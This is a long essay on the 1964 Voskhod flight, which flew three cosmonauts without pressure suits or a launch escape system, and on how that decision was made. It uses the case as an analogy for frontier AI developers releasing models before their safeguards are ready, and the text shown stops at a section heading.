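# Flying Voskhod without a launch escape system, and releasing frontier AI before its safeguards are ready

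## Vostok, Voskhod and the purpose of a launch escape system

On 12 October 1964 the Soviet Union launched Voskhod, the first spacecraft to carry more than one person. Vladimir Komarov, an Air Force pilot, commanded it. His crew were Konstantin Feoktistov, an engineer who had helped design the spacecraft, and Boris Yegorov, a physician. The ship reached orbit 523 seconds after liftoff, circled the Earth for a day and landed with all three men unhurt. The flight looked to people abroad like more proof that the Soviet Union was winning the race to the Moon.

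The crew flew in light woollen trousers, shirts and slippers because three men in pressure suits would not fit in the cabin. Without suits, a serious air leak would have killed them. They also flew without a launch escape system, a rocket that pulls the crew capsule away if the booster carrying it to orbit fails on the pad or early in the ascent. For somewhat under a minute after liftoff, nobody could have saved them if the booster had exploded. Engineers were still developing an escape system. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, calls the decision to fly anyway a "glaring disregard for safety". People inside the Soviet space industry called the mission a "space circus", according to Zak in *World's first space crew flies riskiest mission ever!*

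Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar decision. They can deploy a model once it works, or wait until its safeguards work too. Whether the similarity goes further depends on exactly what the Soviet engineers went without and why they had wanted it.

### The bureau, its rocket and its rivals

Sergei Korolev ran OKB-1, a design bureau outside Moscow that began developing missiles in 1946 and later also built spacecraft. The state kept his identity secret, and the Soviet press called him only the "Chief Designer". His bureau's most important product was the R-7, the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile, which began test flights in 1957. Crews needed eight to ten hours to fuel it, which made it a poor weapon, but it was a very good space launcher. With various upper stages, it grew into a family of rockets that launched the first satellites, the first cosmonauts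 and, in the 11A57 version, Voskhod. According to the spaceflight history site Drew Ex Machina, the 11A57 stood 44 metres tall and weighed 305 tonnes at liftoff.

OKB-1 developed Korolev's first crewed ship, the one-man Vostok, alongside a robotic spy satellite. According to Siddiqi's *Declassified Sources on Gagarin*, Korolev got the project started by proposing a spy satellite that could carry a person. The 11A57 booster also began as a launcher for reconnaissance satellites. By early 1964 Korolev had a capsule that had carried people six times and a booster strong enough for a heavier one, but Soyuz, the ship for several people, was still being designed and was running late.

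Feoktistov led the group of young engineers who designed Vostok. When he was sixteen and scouting for Soviet partisans, the Germans caught him, shot him and left him for dead, and he crawled away after dark. In 1964 he worked on turning Vostok into Voskhod, then flew in it as one of a crew of three. He understood the spacecraft about as well as anyone alive when he took the risk of flying without a launch escape system.

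The cosmonauts mostly belonged to the Air Force, where General Nikolai Kamanin oversaw their training. He and Korolev had both signed the request to launch the first cosmonaut, Ustinov's *Report from D. Ustinov et al to the CPSU CC* (1961), but they later quarrelled over many things. In his diary, which Siddiqi quotes at length, Kamanin listed Voskhod's shortcomings after a meeting about the ship on 21 August 1964. He considered "the absence of crew rescue equipment" the most important, so the men in charge knew it was missing.

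NASA had finished flying its one-man Mercury capsule in 1963. It was preparing the two-man Gemini, which would first carry astronauts in March 1965, and the three-man Apollo, meant for the Moon. The Soviet Union hurried Voskhod in large part because it wanted to put a larger crew in orbit before Gemini flew.

### Vostok's ejection seat

Vostok consisted of a sphere 2.3 metres across, where the pilot sat, and an instrument section behind it, which held the braking rocket that brought the ship out of orbit. An 800-kilogram ejection seat filled much of the sphere. The seat had two separate uses, and the difference between them is central to the story of Voskhod.

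One use was landing. The designers would have needed enormous parachutes and extra landing engines to set the sphere down gently with a person inside, and they did not want the weight, so they had the pilot get out on the way down. About seven kilometres up, explosive bolts blew the hatch off. Two seconds later, a pair of solid-fuel rockets threw out the seat with the pilot in it. At about four kilometres, the pilot left the seat and came down under a personal parachute at some five metres per second. The empty sphere hit the ground about twice as fast. Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space, landed this way on 12 April 1961. According to *Preliminary Report on the Results of the Launch of the Third Vostok-3a* (Korolev, Bushuyev and Tikhonravov, 1961), the capsule came down at 10:48 and Gagarin at 10:53, about a kilometre and a half away.

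The seat also let the pilot escape a failing booster. During the first forty seconds of a launch, ground controllers could send a command that blew the hatch and ejected the pilot. Later in the climb, the sphere could separate from the booster, fall back and land as usual.

Korolev had wanted a better escape system than an ejection seat. According to Siddiqi, he first asked Ivan Kartukov, who designed solid-fuel rockets at another bureau in Moscow, for an escape tower like the one on Mercury. Kartukov's design was too heavy, because Vostok weighed 4.7 tonnes and its booster could put just under five into orbit. Korolev kept pressing for a lighter tower, but Kartukov kept refusing because he feared that a flimsier one would endanger pilots' lives. OKB-1's engineers then proposed the seat instead.

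A launch on 28 July 1960 suggests some caution about how much protection the ejection seat gave. The rocket carried a Vostok prototype with two dogs, Chaika and Lisichka, in a pressurised container in the ejection seat. According to the records of an officer at the tracking station, a combustion chamber in one of the side engines broke up 23.6 seconds after liftoff, and the whole rocket came apart at 38 seconds. The sphere fell to the steppe before its parachute had time to open and cracked on impact, and both dogs died. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Vostok's forgotten precursor leaves lasting legacy*, the procedure for firing the seat early in the ascent was apparently not ready that summer. According to another account, the engineers had blocked all emergency commands for the first fifty seconds so that a failing rocket would at least get clear of the launch site. In either account, nobody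 could fire the seat when the dogs needed it. OKB-1 sped up its work on crew escape afterwards.

If the booster exploded on the pad, Vostok's ejection seat might not throw the pilot far enough away, and a pilot under a parachute would have no shelter from falling debris. Vostok therefore had an "uncovered interval", a part of the launch when no working safeguard protected the pilot from a failure. RussianSpaceWeb's *Emergency Escape Rocket* reports that the engineers on both Vostok and Voskhod accepted that a major failure early in the launch would make rescue unlikely or impossible. That counts a little in Korolev's favour, because the protection Voskhod gave up was partial and no Soviet crew had ever flown with a complete one. But if the booster failed thirty seconds after liftoff, a Vostok pilot had some chance of getting out, while the Voskhod crew would have had none.

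### How an escape tower works

An escape tower deals with the problem by pulling the capsule away from the rocket with the crew still inside. OKB-1 began designing one for Soyuz in 1961, with an explosion on the pad as the worst case. The finished system worked in roughly this order.

A booster failure has to be detected before the escape system can be fired. The Soyuz engineers listed the likely failures and equipped the rocket and the spacecraft to detect them. Gyroscopes detect when the rocket veers off course. Other instruments pick up a loss of pressure in the combustion chambers, stages that separate too soon, or a speed that is too low for that point in the flight. Another sensor detects weightlessness, which during powered ascent can only mean that the engines have stopped pushing. Controllers on the ground can also trigger the escape system by radio.

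The command fires a solid-fuel rocket mounted above the capsule. A solid-fuel motor has no pumps to spin up, so it reaches full thrust almost at once. At the same moment, struts lock the capsule to the protective shell around it, so the rocket pulls the crew away along with the shell. In the original Soyuz version, the motors produced up to 76 tonnes of thrust and the assembly that flew away weighed about 7.6 tonnes. This gives an acceleration of about ten times normal gravity, which matches the limit the designers set for the crew in an escape from the pad. The crew endures this harsh acceleration only for the two to six seconds of the burn.

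In those seconds the capsule gets away from the fire and gains the height its parachute needs to open. From the pad, the rocket would lift the capsule to between 1 and 1.5 kilometres. A small motor then separates the capsule from the shell, the capsule drops free, its parachute opens, and the crew land much as they would after any other flight.

On a successful launch, the escape system is unused weight, so the rocket drops it as early as it can. The first Soyuz towers came off about 160 seconds after liftoff. By then the rocket had left the dense lower air, where a booster that loses control is likely to break up and explode. The engineers judged an explosion much less likely higher up, and they relied on separating the capsule in the ordinary way.

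A tower also lifts everyone in the capsule at once, while each ejection seat needs its own space and its own way out. This difference mattered a great deal in 1964. According to RussianSpaceWeb, when Korolev asked about putting two or even three people into Vostok, Feoktistov answered that not even two ejection seats would fit. Without seats, the crew would lose both the escape during launch and the soft landing. To replace the soft landing, the engineers kept the crew inside the capsule and added a second main parachute and a small rocket that fired just above the ground. Zak recounts in *From Vostok to Voskhod* that they planned to speed up work on the Soyuz tower for escape during launch, but it was not ready in time. Korolev was again waiting for Kartukov, the tower's designer.

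Korolev asked for an escape tower for both Vostok and Voskhod, so he probably thought a crew needed one.

### What the comparison asks of AI

The comparison with AI uses four terms. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm when the main system fails or someone misuses it, such as an escape tower or a filter that stops a model from helping a user build a biological weapon. Public release means making a model available to outside users, either through a service or by publishing its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and agents, before or without public release. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own.

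An AI model can have an uncovered interval even though it has no countdown or first minute of flight. The interval starts when people begin to use the model for something that could go badly wrong, and it lasts until the safeguard against that failure works. It might last a few days or many months, or never end if the developer moves on to the next model first. Internal deployment needs separate treatment because it can start long before public release, when few people outside the company know the model exists.

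The question is whether, and when, AI developers repeat Korolev's choice. "Moving too fast" is too vague a description of that choice to test. A developer follows the Voskhod pattern if it deploys a system before a safeguard it judged necessary is ready, because of a deadline or a rival, and trusts that failure is unlikely. This excludes a company that never thought the safeguard necessary, though that may be a worse mistake than Korolev's, and a company that holds its model back until the safeguard works. Whether a developer that fits the pattern was wrong to go ahead is a separate question. The safe return of Komarov, Feoktistov and Yegorov does not settle it even for Voskhod, since their booster worked and an escape tower would have made no difference.

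## What Voskhod left out and when the crew could not be saved

OKB-1 gave about fifty engineers under Yevgeny Frolov five months to turn Vostok into Voskhod. They kept the sphere and the instrument section but rebuilt the inside to fit three people, which took priority over every other goal. They removed the ejection seat and the pressure suits. They restored some of the lost protection in another form but had no substitute for the rest.

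### Fitting three men into the sphere

The seats were bulky, and according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Voskhod*, the sphere also apparently had too little wall space for a second ejection hatch unless the engineers weakened the structure. They considered a capsule that would split apart around the crew in an emergency, but the only promising idea was to rescue the whole capsule. The plan therefore required both removing the seats and adding the hurried Soyuz escape tower, which was already in the February 1964 design outline that Zak describes.

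According to История.РФ's *Втроем на орбите. Полет космического корабля «Восход-1»*, a popular Russian account of the flight, Voskhod's sphere could have held two men in pressure suits but with no means of ejecting, and fitting three men meant giving up the suits as well. Voskhod 2 supports this account: in March 1965 it carried two men in suits and still had no ejection seats. A two-man Voskhod in 1964 would have matched the size of Gemini's crew and kept the suits, but the crew would still have had no way to escape a failing booster. Feoktistov was the first to propose leaving out both the ejection seats and the suits, and by then Korolev had promised his team a place on the flight.

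The engineers set three couches side by side, at ninety degrees to Vostok's seat, and raised the middle one to make room for the men's shoulders. They left the control panel and optical sight where they had been in Vostok, so Komarov had to look up and to one side to fly the ship, and the panel's lettering ran vertically from where he sat. To save weight they took out a film camera and the equipment for biological experiments. Kamanin complained in his diary that each man had a fifth of the space and air of a Vostok pilot.

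### Flying without suits

A pressure suit is a second airtight container. If the cabin leaks, the suit keeps air around the wearer, who can stay conscious and bring the ship down. Without a suit, a person passes out within seconds of the cabin losing its air.

Korolev argued that flying without spacesuits carried little risk because no Vostok, with or without a pilot, had ever lost pressure in flight, as Drew Ex Machina reports. The engineers added that the life-support system had worked almost without fault. Physicians argued with them, and the Air Force fiercely opposed the idea. Zak writes that Kamanin was apparently the last to give in. Neither side really won the argument on safety, and the crew flew without suits because the cabin had no room for them.

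Korolev's evidence was weaker than it sounds. Vostok had flown six times with people aboard and several more times without. If the chance of losing cabin pressure had been one in ten on each flight, twelve flights in a row would still have passed without a leak about 28 per cent of the time. A clean record of that length showed that leaks were not common, but it could not rule out a very serious risk.

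Voskhod's cabin also differed from the Vostok cabin that had earned the record. Its designers predicted that air would flow out at 180 litres a minute, against 50 on Vostok. At 180 litres a minute the cabin would empty in about 35 minutes, so the published figure probably depends on some unstated condition. The comparison is more useful than the figure itself, because the engineers expected Voskhod to lose air faster than Vostok and were removing the suits at the same time. In 1971 a leak killed the three men of Soyuz 11, who were also flying without suits.

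### Landing and coming back from orbit

The engineers put most of their effort into landing. Voskhod's crew, unlike Vostok's pilots, had to stay inside until the sphere hit the ground, so the engineers gave the sphere two main parachutes, each of 574 square metres, according to История.РФ. These slowed it to between eight and ten metres a second, still fast enough to hurt people. When a 1.2-metre probe hanging below the sphere touched the ground, a solid-fuel rocket on the parachute lines fired and cut the speed to about 0.2 metres a second. The Elbrus couches, which the engineers had started developing for Soyuz, sat on springs with 20 to 30 centimetres of travel to soften the remaining jolt.

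OKB-1 had no spare Voskhod to test this on, even though dozens of similar capsules for spy satellites were coming off the production line. Korolev asked an old colleague, Pyotr Flerov, to take the capsule from Gherman Titov's 1961 orbital flight out of the bureau's museum, fit it with instruments and drop it from an aircraft. Flerov's team dropped it over Crimea on 6 September 1964, but the parachute hatch failed to open and the capsule smashed to pieces. OKB-1 traced the fault to its own firing circuit, which it had to redesign, and the launch slipped by a month. A second drop on 5 October went as planned, according to Zak. The next day an uncrewed Voskhod went into orbit under the cover name Kosmos 47, with dummies in the couches. It landed safely, and the crew took off five days later.

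Korolev accepted a delay for the landing system but not for the escape system. Every flight has to land, so a faulty landing system would probably have killed the crew even if the booster worked. The crew would need the escape system only if the booster failed, and Korolev could hope that it would not.

The new landing system still left the Voskhod crew completely dependent on the capsule's parachutes, which a Vostok pilot never needed because he ejected before they opened. Kamanin noted this in his diary in the same sentence as the lack of rescue equipment for launch.

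Vostok had also protected its pilot against a failure of the braking engine. It flew low enough for the thin air to drag it down within about ten days, and it carried ten days of supplies. Voskhod's three crew members would have used up those supplies in roughly three days, and the engineers cut them further to save weight. Their August 1964 draft plan allowed for one full day of safe flight, while Zak gives two days. On either figure, a crew stranded in orbit would have died before the ship came down by itself.

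The engineers therefore added a second braking engine on top of the sphere. It weighed 143 kilograms, more than half of it solid propellant, and gave about twelve tonnes of thrust for two seconds, which was enough to bring the capsule down. They also added sensors that determined the ship's orientation from the layer of charged particles around the Earth. Vostok's automatic system had needed the Sun in view, but the new sensors also worked on the night side. Both additions made leaving orbit safer on Voskhod than on Vostok.

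But the crew could have used the spare engine only on certain orbits. Zak's *Voskhod flight plan* lists four: the 18th, 33rd, 48th and 49th. Each orbit took about an hour and a half, so the first chance came roughly a day after launch and the second a day later. By the 48th orbit, almost three days into the flight, the supplies would have run out on either estimate. If the main engine had failed at the end of the first day, the crew would have had one good chance to get home and perhaps one more.

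### The escape system that was not ready

The Soyuz tower was the only launch escape system the engineers could turn to. After the preliminary design of 1961, OKB-1 studied launch escape in 1962 with the Flight Research Institute, a Soviet centre for testing aircraft. The institute tested a prototype, and the results supported pulling the whole capsule away. In 1963 the engineers designed the structure and wrote the specifications. According to RussianSpaceWeb, they also had to adjust the main parachute so that it could open after an escape.

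Voskhod then needed the system years before Soyuz would. Korolev told Kartukov's bureau at Plant No. 81 in Moscow to speed up its work on the solid-fuel rocket. A working system also had to detect booster failures, and as late as 1964 Korolev's deputy Konstantin Bushuyev held a meeting to settle which ones. By August, when Frolov's group finished its draft plan, the engineers knew that Plant No. 81 would not have a working escape tower in time.

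The escape system was late by much more than a few weeks. In 1965 the engineers found that the protective shell around Soyuz could not come away in one piece without hitting the service module, the part of the ship that stays behind in an escape. They split the shell into upper and lower sections and added four folding fins to stabilize the shortened upper section. The system made its two test flights from the ground in 1966 and 1967. During one, noise from the motors blew out panels of the shell, and the engineers had to reinforce it.

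The first of those test flights came more than a year after Voskhod landed. The layout of Soyuz caused some of the delay, and engineers working only on Voskhod might have finished sooner. But a short postponement would not have given Komarov's crew an escape tower. Waiting for one more or less meant waiting for Soyuz, and Voskhod was flown because Soyuz was late.

Fitting an unfinished escape tower would have put a large solid-fuel rocket above the crew's heads, which is dangerous if it fires at the wrong moment. On 14 December 1966 the escape system of an uncrewed Soyuz fired by accident on the pad and three people died. Korolev therefore had a decent reason to leave a half-tested escape system off the rocket, but that reason did not justify flying a crew before the system was ready.

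### From the countdown to orbit

The danger of flying without an escape system depended on when the booster failed. The table below matches the rescue options in OKB-1's draft plan to the stages of the climb. The engine times come from *Voskhod rocket*, a reference page on the 11A57. According to ESA's *The flight of Vostok 1*, the shroud, the shell that protected the spacecraft from the air, came off Gagarin's rocket 156 seconds after liftoff. Voskhod flew on a related booster, so its shroud may have come off a few seconds earlier or later.

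| Time after liftoff | What the rocket was doing | What a booster failure would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Final countdown | Standing on the pad with its fuel aboard | No means of escape |
| 0 to about 27 seconds | Climbing on four side boosters and the core | No means of escape |
| About 27 to 44 seconds | Still climbing on the same engines | A very small chance of survival |
| 44 to 119 seconds | Still climbing on the same engines | The capsule separates, falls and lands by parachute, if it can get clear |
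| 119 to about 156 seconds | Climbing on the core, with the shroud still on | The same |
| About 156 to 501 seconds | Climbing on the core until about 301 seconds, then on the upper stage | The capsule separates with no shroud in the way and lands on Soviet territory |
| 501 to 523 seconds | Finishing the upper-stage burn | The same, but the capsule lands outside Soviet territory |

The sources disagree about how long after liftoff the crew could not be saved. Kamanin wrote in August 1964 that they had no rescue equipment for the first 27 seconds. In the draft plan of the same month, the engineers wrote that it would be "difficult" to save the cosmonauts during the first 25 to 44 seconds, an understatement given that the ship had no escape system. RussianSpaceWeb puts the gap at 40 or 50 seconds, and Drew Ex Machina at about 45. A much longer figure of two and a half minutes also circulates.

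Most of these numbers fit together. История.РФ divides the period in two, with no chance of rescue for the first 27 seconds and a tiny chance for the next 17, which makes 44. The site is not a strong authority, since it says the booster had four stages when the 11A57 had three. But its division explains how Kamanin and the engineers could write down different figures in the same month. Kamanin was probably counting only the seconds when rescue was impossible, and the engineers' upper figure also included those when it was very unlikely.

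The chances probably improved with height, because a capsule that breaks away near the ground has no time to open its parachutes. The two dogs lost in the July 1960 launch died this way. Their capsule was an earlier one with a different parachute system, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nobody should count the period from 27 to 44 seconds as protected.

The case that the crew could not be saved for the first two and a half minutes rests on the shroud. Until it came off, the capsule sat inside it on top of the rocket, and Voskhod had no escape tower to pull the capsule and shroud away. Vostok's shroud had a large opening through which the pilot could eject. According to some accounts, in an emergency between about 40 and 150 seconds into a Vostok flight, controllers would have shut down the engines and the pilot would have ejected once the rocket had fallen low enough. Voskhod's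 crew could not have done this because they had no ejection seats. If those accounts are right, Voskhod had fewer options than Vostok during this part of the climb, and Drew Ex Machina is too generous to Voskhod in treating the two ships as equal after 45 seconds.

The best-supported figure for how long after liftoff the crew had no rescue procedure is still 44 seconds. It comes from the people who designed the ship, Kamanin's figure falls within it, and the later histories give figures close to it. After that point the engineers had a procedure, but they had less reason to be confident that it would work while the shroud was on. The two-and-a-half-minute figure is therefore too high as a measure of the time without a procedure, but reasonable as a warning about how long the odds may have stayed poor.

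Forty-four seconds is about a twelfth of the climb to orbit. None of these figures includes the time before liftoff, when the crew lay on top of a fuelled rocket with no way to escape. On the first Soyuz ships, the escape system was active from fifteen minutes before launch. As the three men climbed the gantry on 12 October, Feoktistov saw a huge junkyard of debris from seven years of launch accidents, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The USSR launches world's first space crew*. The sight did not spoil his excitement, but his doubts about the booster came back during the long wait in the cabin.

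## How the decision to fly was made

Korolev's official plan for 1964 included four more Vostok launches but no three-man flight. Siddiqi lists a thirty-day flight for an animal, a flight of up to eight days for one cosmonaut, and a pair of ships that would fly together for up to ten days. Soyuz would take over early in 1965.

By early February 1964 that plan had collapsed. OKB-1 wanted 80 million roubles to build four Soyuz ships in 1964, but the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw the arms and space industries, had committed 30 million. A decree of December 1963 still called for Soyuz test flights before the end of 1964, but according to RussianSpaceWeb, Korolev's deputy Boris Chertok remembered the engineers joking that not even a porcupine could fly on Soyuz in 1964. On 1 February Leonid Smirnov, who chaired the commission, turned down the four extra Vostoks as well.

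Gemini was going to change its orbit and stay in space for up to two weeks. None of Korolev's four Vostok flights would have seemed impressive by comparison.

On 4 February Korolev received an order to stop work on the one-man Vostoks and use the four ships he had to fly a crew of three before the end of the year. Kamanin recorded the order the next day and gave two reasons for it, neither of which concerned what the crew would do in orbit. Soyuz would not fly in 1964, and the Americans might get ahead with Gemini and Apollo.

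On 8 February OKB-1 produced a document on preparing a three-seat ship, in which Korolev wrote that the flight would keep the Soviet Union in the lead in space. Three days later he had a heart attack during a meeting and spent several days in hospital. On 13 March the Military-Industrial Commission approved the project, and Smirnov signed a decision that set the first crewed launch for the first half of August. On 25 March Smirnov and other officials recommended the flight to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. On 13 April the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, issued a joint decree that made the flight state policy. The decree also covered the ship for the spacewalk mission that became Voskhod 2, because NASA was planning a spacewalk too.

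The officials set the launch date before the engineers knew what they could build by then. Frolov's group finished its draft plan in August, the month the ship was supposed to fly.

### Khrushchev or Korolev

In the popular version, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev telephoned Korolev and demanded three men in orbit. Vasily Mishin, Korolev's first deputy, gave this account in 1990. An engineer at OKB-1 told Chertok that he had been in Korolev's office when the call came. The Russian historian Georgiy Vetrov added that Korolev agreed to the flight on the condition that Khrushchev commit himself more firmly to sending people to the Moon, though by Vetrov's own account nobody stated this bargain explicitly.

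Khrushchev did later give Korolev his Moon programme. Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, dates Khrushchev's personal approval to a Kremlin meeting on 17 July 1964, and the decree to 3 August. The timing fits a bargain made in February, but it fits the ordinary explanation just as well: Korolev had been pushing for a landing since mid-1963, and the Soviet leaders were slowly realising that NASA was serious about Apollo.

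Khrushchev's son Sergei told Siddiqi in 1996 that the three-man flight was Korolev's idea. He said his father had never heard of the American plans and did not care much about such things, and he called the supposed bargain over the Moon stupid. Feoktistov also remembered Korolev as the first person to ask him about putting two or three people into a Vostok, and there is some evidence that Korolev was thinking about a three-seater as early as February 1963. RussianSpaceWeb adds that Khrushchev could hardly have settled on three, rather than four or five, unless Korolev had already told him what might fit. Apollo's planned crew of three weakens that argument, since it would be reason enough for a politician to pick the same number.

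Most of these witnesses were speaking decades later and had someone to protect. Mishin had been Korolev's deputy. Sergei Khrushchev was defending his father, and in the 1960s he had worked for Vladimir Chelomey, Korolev's rival. His claim that his father did not much care is hard to accept fully. On the day of the launch, Nikita Khrushchev waited about forty minutes for the customary call from the launch site, then had an aide call Smirnov and shouted at him for not reporting. This suggests that he cared about the flight's success, but not necessarily that he had ordered it.

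Kamanin's diary is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time and had little wish to flatter anyone. In February he described an order from above, without naming Khrushchev, and wrote that he had never seen Korolev so bewildered. On 21 March he named the "initiators" of the three-seat Vostok as Smirnov, Korolev himself, Academy of Sciences president Mstislav Keldysh, and Dmitri Ustinov, who had run the Military-Industrial Commission before Smirnov.

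The two entries can both be true, although they look contradictory. In February Korolev kept repeating that he could not understand how anyone could refuse to go on building Vostoks. He also said that nobody could turn a one-seat ship into a three-seat ship in a few months. He had probably floated the idea for about a year and was still appalled when his superiors adopted it, cancelled his other flights to make room for it and gave him until August. Siddiqi thinks it more than likely that someone in the Party or the government gave the order, but doubts that the evidence against Khrushchev holds up. He suggests Leonid Brezhnev, then the Party secretary responsible for defence and space, or somebody further down. The minutes that might settle the question were still secret when he wrote.

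Which version is true matters less for the crew's safety than the long argument over it suggests, because in neither does anyone in the Kremlin tell Korolev to leave out the escape system. The order fixed the number of men and the year, which left the engineers very little room, but Korolev and his engineers themselves decided to carry on when they learned that the escape tower would be late.

### How the objections ended

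The ship's designers were the first to object. Feoktistov recalled in a 1991 television interview that his group told Korolev the flight would be unsafe and that it would be better to wait for Soyuz. He said Korolev "outwitted us" in February 1964 by promising a seat to an engineer from the bureau if they could build a three-seat ship out of Vostok. The group had rough sketches ready within days.

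Korolev's offer gave the people who objected a reason to want the flight, but it didn't answer their objection, because it made the ship no safer and brought Soyuz no closer to being ready. Feoktistov, who had argued for waiting, went on to propose leaving out the ejection seats and spacesuits.

Korolev's decision to offer Feoktistov a seat had some merit. A designer who is going to fly in the ship has every reason to get the details right, and Feoktistov would not have accepted if he had thought the flight suicidal. But unlike the colleagues who had objected alongside him, Feoktistov would get to go into space if the ship flew, and only if it flew. He badly wanted to go, so he was poorly placed to judge whether it should fly.

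Feoktistov nearly stayed on the ground too. Korolev sent fourteen of his engineers for medical screening, and the doctors passed only Feoktistov. Kamanin was outraged even at that, and asked how anyone could put a man in a spaceship who had ulcers, poor eyesight, a deformed spine and fingers missing from his left hand. A deputy minister of health signed a certificate in Feoktistov's favour under pressure from Korolev, and the Air Force backed down.

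Kamanin had more standing to object than the engineers. He was responsible for the cosmonauts, he did not work for Korolev, and he sat on the State Commission, which had to approve the launch. His diary entry on the missing rescue equipment was prompted by a meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission on 21 August. Korolev and the other chief designers reported on their progress there, and the commission agreed to launch an uncrewed ship by 5 September and a crewed one between 15 and 20 September.

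Over the next month Kamanin did fight Korolev hard, but over who would fly. He wanted an Air Force doctor, Vasili Lazarev, in the third seat. Korolev wanted Yegorov, whose father was an influential member of the Academy of Medical Sciences. RussianSpaceWeb's *Voskhod crew* describes the choice of Yegorov as a way for Korolev to stay on good terms with another powerful institution. Party officials rejected the pilot Boris Volynov because his mother was Jewish, and the scientist Georgiy Katys because the state had shot his father in 1931, though it had since cleared his father's name.

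On 18 September the leading members of the State Commission met to settle the crew. Its chairman, Georgiy Tyulin, sided with Korolev. Only Kamanin and his superior, Marshal Sergei Rudenko, were opposed, and Korolev shouted that the Air Force was always getting in the way. Rudenko gave in the next day. Kamanin gave in a little later, out of exhaustion, according to Siddiqi. On 9 October Kamanin formally proposed Komarov, Feoktistov and Yegorov to the State Commission, seven weeks after he had written that the crew would have no means of rescue.

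Kamanin had already resisted Korolev over the pressure suits and lost, and by late August the Central Committee had decreed the flight. His vote alone would probably not have stopped it, so it would be unfair to call his conduct simple cowardice. The State Commission was not well placed to stop the flight either, because its members included Korolev and Keldysh, two of the four men Kamanin had named as initiators.

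### What the crew knew

Feoktistov knew all about the period during launch when the crew would have no means of escape, because he had designed the spacecraft that way. The evidence for Komarov and Yegorov is less direct. Both were among the seven candidates who attended the meeting of 21 August. Komarov had trained as a backup pilot for Vostok, and Yegorov had served with the parachute teams that went out to recover Vostok cosmonauts, so both must have known that the ejection seat was gone. They very likely understood what that meant for a launch, but there is no record of anyone telling them how long they would be without a means of escape.

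They also had little reason to ask about booster failures, because a candidate who did would have been risking his seat. All seven men at the August meeting reported that they were ready to fly, after a few months of training at most. They were competing for three places, and Kamanin kept them guessing. More than two weeks after the commission had chosen the crew, the candidates still had only rumours to go on. Katys judged his chances by the cars, since Feoktistov and Yegorov had been given Volgas to drive around Moscow and he had a clunker.

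The crew's consent matters somewhat, and Feoktistov's matters quite a lot. But it is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, because anyone who refused stood to lose a flight into space.

### A month for the parachute

The August launch date had already slipped when the capsule crashed in Crimea on 6 September, and the landing system had been giving trouble. By mid-August engineers had done ten landing tests, probably without a full-size capsule, and on 29 August a parachute hatch came off when it should not have. After the crash Korolev accepted a further delay of about a month, and on 18 September Chertok told the State Commission that OKB-1 was at fault.

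Nobody seems to have proposed flying the crew on the old firing circuit, yet in the same weeks the same people went ahead without an escape system. The obvious explanation is still that every crew has to land, but few have to escape.

The danger from a missing or unreliable safeguard is the chance that the crew will need it multiplied by the chance that it will fail them. Anyone who had just seen a capsule smashed to pieces would have rated that danger far higher for the parachute than for the missing escape tower, and would have been right to fix the parachute first.

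But this explains only the order of priorities, and two other pieces of equipment are exceptions. The crew would need the spare braking engine only if the main one failed, but the engineers installed it anyway. On 29 September, a telemetry unit, which sends measurements to the ground, broke down in the spacecraft. The crew could have flown and landed without it, but the engineers lost a week taking the ship apart to replace it.

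The spare engine and the telemetry unit took little time to add. OKB-1 had already planned a spare braking engine for the longer Vostok flights that Smirnov cancelled, so it did not have to start from scratch. A week's delay for the telemetry and a month's for the parachute were acceptable because Gemini had still not carried anyone. Waiting for the escape tower would have let Gemini fly first.

Korolev's choices make most sense if both things mattered. He would presumably have waited as long as it took for a working parachute. He would probably also have waited for the tower if Kartukov had needed another month, since he had ordered it and pressed for it. But he would not give up the race to wait for a safeguard that the crew would probably never use. He could not move NASA's date, but his own schedule was more flexible than it looked. He had promised Khrushchev a flight in August, and nothing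 happened to him when it took place in October.

A crashed capsule is also much harder to ignore than a missing escape tower. After the failed drop, the State Commission had a wreck, a known cause and a repair to order. The tower was late from the start, so nobody had to report at any particular point that it had failed.

### The last checks

Repairs to the parachute system ran so late that in September the engineers expected to launch the uncrewed ship before they had the results of the new drop tests. The week lost to the telemetry unit gave them time to finish the retest first. On 5 October Korolev flew to Crimea and watched from a helicopter as the capsule came down safely. The next day he was back at the launch site for the uncrewed flight.

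That ship, Kosmos 47, launched at ten in the morning Moscow time and landed a day and eighteen minutes later. A strong wind then dragged the capsule about 160 metres. This was not a major concern, because a crew could have released the parachute by hand.

The complete capsule had now crashed once and then landed safely twice. Two successes are weak evidence, because a capsule that failed one landing in three would still land safely twice in a row 44 per cent of the time. The engineers had better grounds for confidence than that figure suggests, since they had found the cause of the crash, rebuilt the circuit and tested parts of the system separately. They had met their own standards for the landing. But they had no launch escape system to test, and on launch safety the uncrewed flight showed only that the booster had worked once more.

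The State Commission met on 9 October under Tyulin. It dealt with the remaining technical questions, including a failed ground test of an engine, which the engineers blamed on the test stand. The commission approved the crew unanimously and set the launch for the morning of 12 October. The three cosmonauts were in the room, and the others wished them luck.

On the evening of 11 October the telemetry system failed again. Korolev called its designer, Aleksei Bogomolov, a coward in front of the senior members of the commission and told him to get out. Kamanin, who was there, wrote that Korolev needed a quarter of an hour to calm down before he could telephone Ustinov about the next day's launch. Engineers replaced the transmitter on the pad. In the morning the commission met briefly 200 metres from the rocket, and all the chief designers declared the ship ready. Korolev was apparently so nervous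 that he shook.

### What the public heard

The public, in the Soviet Union and abroad, learned nothing of this beforehand. Officials had given the converted Vostok a new name, Voskhod ("sunrise"), so that it would pass for a new kind of ship, and had hidden the test flight among the Kosmos satellites. When they announced the launch, they did not explain that the crew had no way to escape a failing booster. They disclosed that the men had flown without pressure suits, but presented this as an advantage because the crew could move more freely.

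Secrecy also limited who could object. Newspapers, foreign engineers and the crew's relatives could not ask about the danger in the first minute of the flight, so only the people who had built the ship, ordered it or hoped to fly in it could raise the question.

The disguise worked very well abroad. One American official reportedly called Voskhod the prototype of a "space cruiser". RussianSpaceWeb quotes Chertok as writing later, "We wished it was true."

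## The risk taken on the booster, in numbers

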